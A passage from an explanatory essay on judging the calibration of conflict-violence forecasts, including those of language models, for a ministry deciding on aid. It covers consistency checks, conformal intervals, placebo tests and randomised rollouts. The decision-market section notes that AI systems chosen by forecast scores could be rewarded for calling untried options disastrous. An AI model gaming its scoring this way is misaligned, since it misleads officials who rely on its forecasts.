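Lower scores are better, so B does better if each outcome occurs once, because A was confident of peace and scores badly when 101 people die. But if peace is nine times as common as 101 deaths, A averages 9.09 and B still averages 30. B is the better forecast only if the deaths occur more than about 36% of the time. Two outcomes are far too few for the ministry to choose between the forecasters.

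### Measured overconfidence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of political experts. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't happen.

Government officials are also overconfident when they answer quickly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Almost all of the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement. Two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence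 significantly.

Most of these questions were about current facts, and the officials were filling in a survey, so their working forecasts may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were *under*confident. Still, a ministry shouldn't assume that its own staff will notice when an AI system's forecasts are overconfident.

Researchers have seldom checked the calibration of conflict models. A 2022 review by the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data found that many models gave risks as percentages, but their builders mainly tested how well the models separated conflict from peace. Some builders reported Brier scores without examining calibration in detail. In one comparison, a model built by the Water, Peace and Security partnership scored 0.084, while a simple model based only on where conflict was already under way scored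 0.057 (lower is better). *Machine learning for humanitarian forecasting* (Gavrilă, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, surveyed 32 studies and found only two that calculated confidence intervals by resampling or used simulations to measure uncertainty. People who use the other models have little way of knowing whether those models are well calibrated.

There is little evidence on how well calibrated language models are about conflict. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether deaths would escalate in 310 cases from five countries. They tried six prompting methods, five of which made the model review its first answer. They then rescaled its stated confidence to fit past outcomes, so their scores don't show how overconfident it was originally. After rescaling, all six methods had Brier scores of 0.165 or 0.166. Deaths escalated in 21% of the cases,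 and forecasting 21% every time would also score 0.166. The model's confidence therefore barely distinguished the cases that escalated from those that didn't, even though one of the prompts clearly improved its yes-or-no answers.

The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on just asking a model whether it is sure. General reflection lowered Llama's confidence by about the same amount whether or not deaths later escalated.

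Evidence from other subjects is mixed:

- *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a leading model chose 87 unsolved mathematical conjectures and gave itself an average chance of 62% of solving each one. It solved nine, or 10%. The conjectures it rated highest were still the likeliest to be solved.
- *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions and mostly did worse than the base rate.
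- *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in forecasts of football matches. It averaged the probabilities of seven models, which tends to remove extreme answers, and football offers far more past results to learn from than war does.

The mathematics result may be the most relevant to advice, because the model was judging whether its own plan would work. A ministry requests a similar judgement when it asks an AI system how likely the system's recommended convoy is to succeed, but the ministry will seldom learn as clearly whether the judgement was right.

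### Two ways to get better ranges

Conflict researchers have tried to correct overconfidence by forecasting a full distribution of death tolls for each place and month. One way to do this is with a quantile forest, which uses the whole spread of death tolls from similar past cases as its forecast, whereas an ordinary random forest gives only their average.

Mittermaier and colleagues chose among this method and two related ones, then built each forecast from 1,000 numbers. For example, if their first model gave a 5% chance of any deaths, they drew 50 numbers from a second model's distribution for violent months and set the other 950 to zero. This lets a forecast for a quiet district include a small chance of a massacre. In the 2018 backtest, their interval score was 25% better than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 2022, when a few places had enormous death tolls, it was only 2% better.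 They describe their intervals as still fairly wide.

Conformal prediction adds intervals to any model's forecasts. The forecaster holds back some past cases when fitting the model, uses the model to predict them, and finds the error that only 10% of those predictions exceeded. If that error is 20 deaths, a new forecast of 30 becomes an interval of 10 to 50. On average, at least 90% of future outcomes will fall inside such intervals, provided future cases are like the past ones.

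Most country-months have no conflict deaths, so a method can reach that 90% average by covering nearly all the peaceful months while missing many of the violent ones. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, solve this by grouping the held-out cases by number of deaths and calculating a separate error limit for each group. Their prediction then includes every possible death toll that is within its own group's limit.

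For example, suppose the limit is 12 for months with no deaths and 60 for months with 55 to 148 deaths. If the model predicts 10 deaths, the interval will include 0, which is within 12 of the prediction, and 55 to 70, which are within 60 of it. The interval may have gaps, which some officials will find odd, but "probably nothing, possibly dozens of deaths" is a reasonable description of many tense places.

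Randahl and colleagues tested this on one of the models that make up VIEWS, using data from 2000 to 2022. The table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the actual death toll.

| Method | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling past errors | 90% | 100% | 29% |
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Quantile forest | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Conformal, two groups | 90% | 90% | 90% |
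| Conformal, seven groups | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Resampling's intervals missed 71% of the months in which people died, although a ministry that looked only at the first column would think the method was perfectly calibrated. The quantile forest did well overall but covered only 80% of the months with at least 149 deaths. Separate conformal limits corrected both problems but widened the intervals.

The test was easier than real forecasting because the researchers assigned months to the fitting, calibration and test sets at random, so the model could be fitted on data from months later than those it was tested on. They report that a chronological test gave similar results, with coverage slightly too low for the largest death tolls. The guarantee also depends on the future resembling the past, and a new kind of war would break that assumption when the ministry most needed a reliable range.

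### Why extreme events leave calibration poorly tested

Checking a small probability takes many forecasts. Suppose a system gives each of 100 districts a 1% risk of violence, but the true risk is 2%. There is still a 40% chance that violence will occur in at most one of them, so the system could look well calibrated while understating the risk by half.

Real cases are even less informative because they aren't independent. If one war spreads across 20 districts, the ministry has evidence from only one war. In the data that Randahl and colleagues used, the deadliest 1% of country-months accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths. How accurate a forecaster's estimates of extreme violence look therefore depends on a few wars.

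A system's score can also depend largely on how many people die in the period it forecasts. Mittermaier and colleagues' average CRPS was nearly nine times worse in 2022 than in 2018, and across their six test years it rose and fell almost exactly with the total number of deaths. The ministry should therefore compare a system's score only with those of other forecasts for the same months, never with its own score from a calmer year.

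Combining different kinds of places can also hide errors, since a model might overstate the risk in countries at war and understate it in peaceful ones, yet look calibrated overall. The OCHA review recommends checking separately whether models give reliable risks for new conflicts. Few new conflicts are available to check, so a ministry reading a reliability table should ask how many separate outbreaks each row is based on.

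### How a calibrated forecaster can be wrong about every effect

Even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't test the advice. In another invented country, the ministry sends aid to 100 tense districts and none to 100 calm ones. An AI system forecasts each district's risk of violence with and without aid.

| | Forecast with aid | Forecast without aid | True risk with aid | True risk without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
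| Tense districts (aid sent) | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Calm districts (no aid) | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The ministry sends aid to the tense districts and not to the calm ones. Violence breaks out in 30 tense districts and 10 calm ones, exactly as the system forecast, so its calibration is perfect. But the system also claims that aid lowers the risk of violence by 20 points in tense districts and 5 points in calm ones, when aid actually raises it by 10 and 5 points respectively. The record doesn't reveal these errors, because the ministry never sees the tense districts without aid or the calm ones with it.

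A second system that knew all the true risks would have the same Brier score and recommend the opposite policy. The ministry couldn't use their scores to choose between them, however many years of forecasts it collected.

If the ministry follows the first system's advice and extends aid to the calm districts, about 15 of them will have violence instead of the predicted 5. That exposes one error, although officials may blame a bad year. The larger error stays hidden as long as aid to the tense districts continues. Each year the ministry will see 30 outbreaks there and believe its aid prevented 20, when the aid actually caused 10.

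### Checks the ministry can make before it acts

Some checks don't require an observed outcome, so they can also test claims about what would have happened under the option not chosen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists only if the stated probabilities contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.3% for the next range, and 81.7% for the two ranges combined, although the first two figures add up to 78.3%.

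Fifteen models answered such questions about share prices. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the money staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the most consistent model about ten times less consistent, and adding a news headline about the company also made it less consistent. Models with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate.

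The ministry could ask for separate estimates of the risk of violence north of the river, south of it, and in at least one of the two areas if it sends aid. To be consistent, the last estimate must be no lower than either of the others and no higher than their sum. Failing this test is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but passing is much weaker evidence for trusting them, since both systems in the example above could pass.

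The ministry could also word the same question in 20 ways and record the difference between the risks with and without aid each time. If the sign of the difference keeps changing, the ministry should treat the effect as unknown. Muki and Owolabi point out that a changed answer is hard to interpret without knowing whether the case was ambiguous to start with. The ministry could therefore include a few questions with obvious answers, such as whether giving weapons to both militias would reduce the killing.

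These runs cost little, but all 20 answers could repeat one mistake from the training data. Officials might also keep only the wording that supports what they already wanted to do, so they should settle the list of wordings in advance and save every answer. If the prompts name villages or informants, sending those prompts to an outside company could put people in danger.

A placebo outcome is one that the action can't have affected. If the system estimates the effect of this year's aid from data, the ministry can have it apply the same method to violence two years ago, before anyone had planned the programme. The estimated effect should be close to zero. A large one would show that the method is picking up where officials send aid. This check needs only old records and some of an analyst's time, but a method can pass it and still be wrong if something new, such as a change of governor, affected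 both the aid and the violence. If good records don't exist, collecting them may mean questioning people about past attacks, which can distress or endanger them and brings them no direct benefit.

The ministry can also ask for rival causal graphs, preferably from different systems and from people who know the region. One graph might lead from aid to cheaper grain to fewer recruits, and another from aid to looting to fights between militias. If the first is right, grain prices should fall before recruitment does. If the second is right, attacks should begin along the convoy routes, perhaps before prices move. Writing down these predictions lets the ministry learn something in the first weeks instead of waiting a year for the total number of attacks.

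Experts need days to draw good rival graphs, and explanations that nobody has thought of can't be tested. Some graphs also make identical predictions about everything the ministry can observe. Testing the looting graph raises an ethical problem, because the evidence that would confirm it is people getting hurt. Before the first truck leaves, the ministry should decide how many attacks would make it stop sending trucks.

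### Checks that use the ministry's own decisions

The easiest way to prepare for a later test is to record two forecasts for every decision, one for acting and one for not acting. Each should state the amount of aid, the places, the dates and what counts as violence. Someone must then record what officials did, which seems to be rare. *Data analytics to support early warning and early action* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 studies on forecasting conflict and atrocities and found none that documented a resulting change in policy or programmes.

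Paired forecasts take almost no effort to make, but on their own they leave half of the forecast numbers unscored. They also create a record that officials knew of a danger and chose not to act, which is good for accountability but may tempt officials to stop asking for forecasts.

Scoring only the chosen action also creates a bad incentive, which economists and computer scientists have studied in decision markets. Traders in these markets bet on what would happen under each option, and the organiser picks the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. A trader can therefore call a good option disastrous and lose nothing, because the organiser will reject it and never learn how it would have turned out. A ministry that selects AI systems by their scores could reward the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

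In 2011 the computer scientist Yiling Chen and three colleagues showed that choosing partly at random solves the problem. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and forecasts for unlikely options must count for more in the scoring. If the ministry follows the recommendation 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time, a forecast for the opposite action should count ten times as much as it otherwise would. On average, each forecast then affects the score as much as it would if the ministry could observe both outcomes.

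Withholding aid from only a few districts makes learning slow. Suppose the system recommends aid for 200 districts and a lottery withholds it from 20 of them. If violence occurs in about 30% of the districts with aid and 40% of those without, the estimated difference of 10 points will have a margin of error of more than 20 points. Splitting the districts evenly would reduce the margin to about 13 points, but 100 districts would then go without aid that the ministry believed would help them.

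The theory also requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. No ministry should accept a 1% chance of shelling a town to keep its forecasters accurate, or deny food to starving people by lottery. It can randomise only among options it would be willing to defend to the people affected. For example, it might choose at random between two convoy routes, between food and cash, or among equally needy districts when sending the last trucks.

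A staged rollout is often easier to defend because every district eventually gets the aid. A lottery decides the order, and the ministry compares districts that have the aid with those still waiting. This suits a ministry without enough trucks to reach everyone at once. Each wave also lets the ministry compare the system's paired forecasts with the real differences, and stop if the aid is making things worse.

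The comparison ends when the last district gets its food, so the ministry can't use it to measure effects that take years to appear. The comparison can also be distorted earlier if militias attack the waiting districts because they know the convoys are coming, as insurgents seem to have done in the Philippines. Waiting can also kill people, so where hunger is already severe, the ministry should send food to the worst-off districts first and use the lottery only for the rest. It will then have no good estimate of how aid affects violence in the hungriest places.
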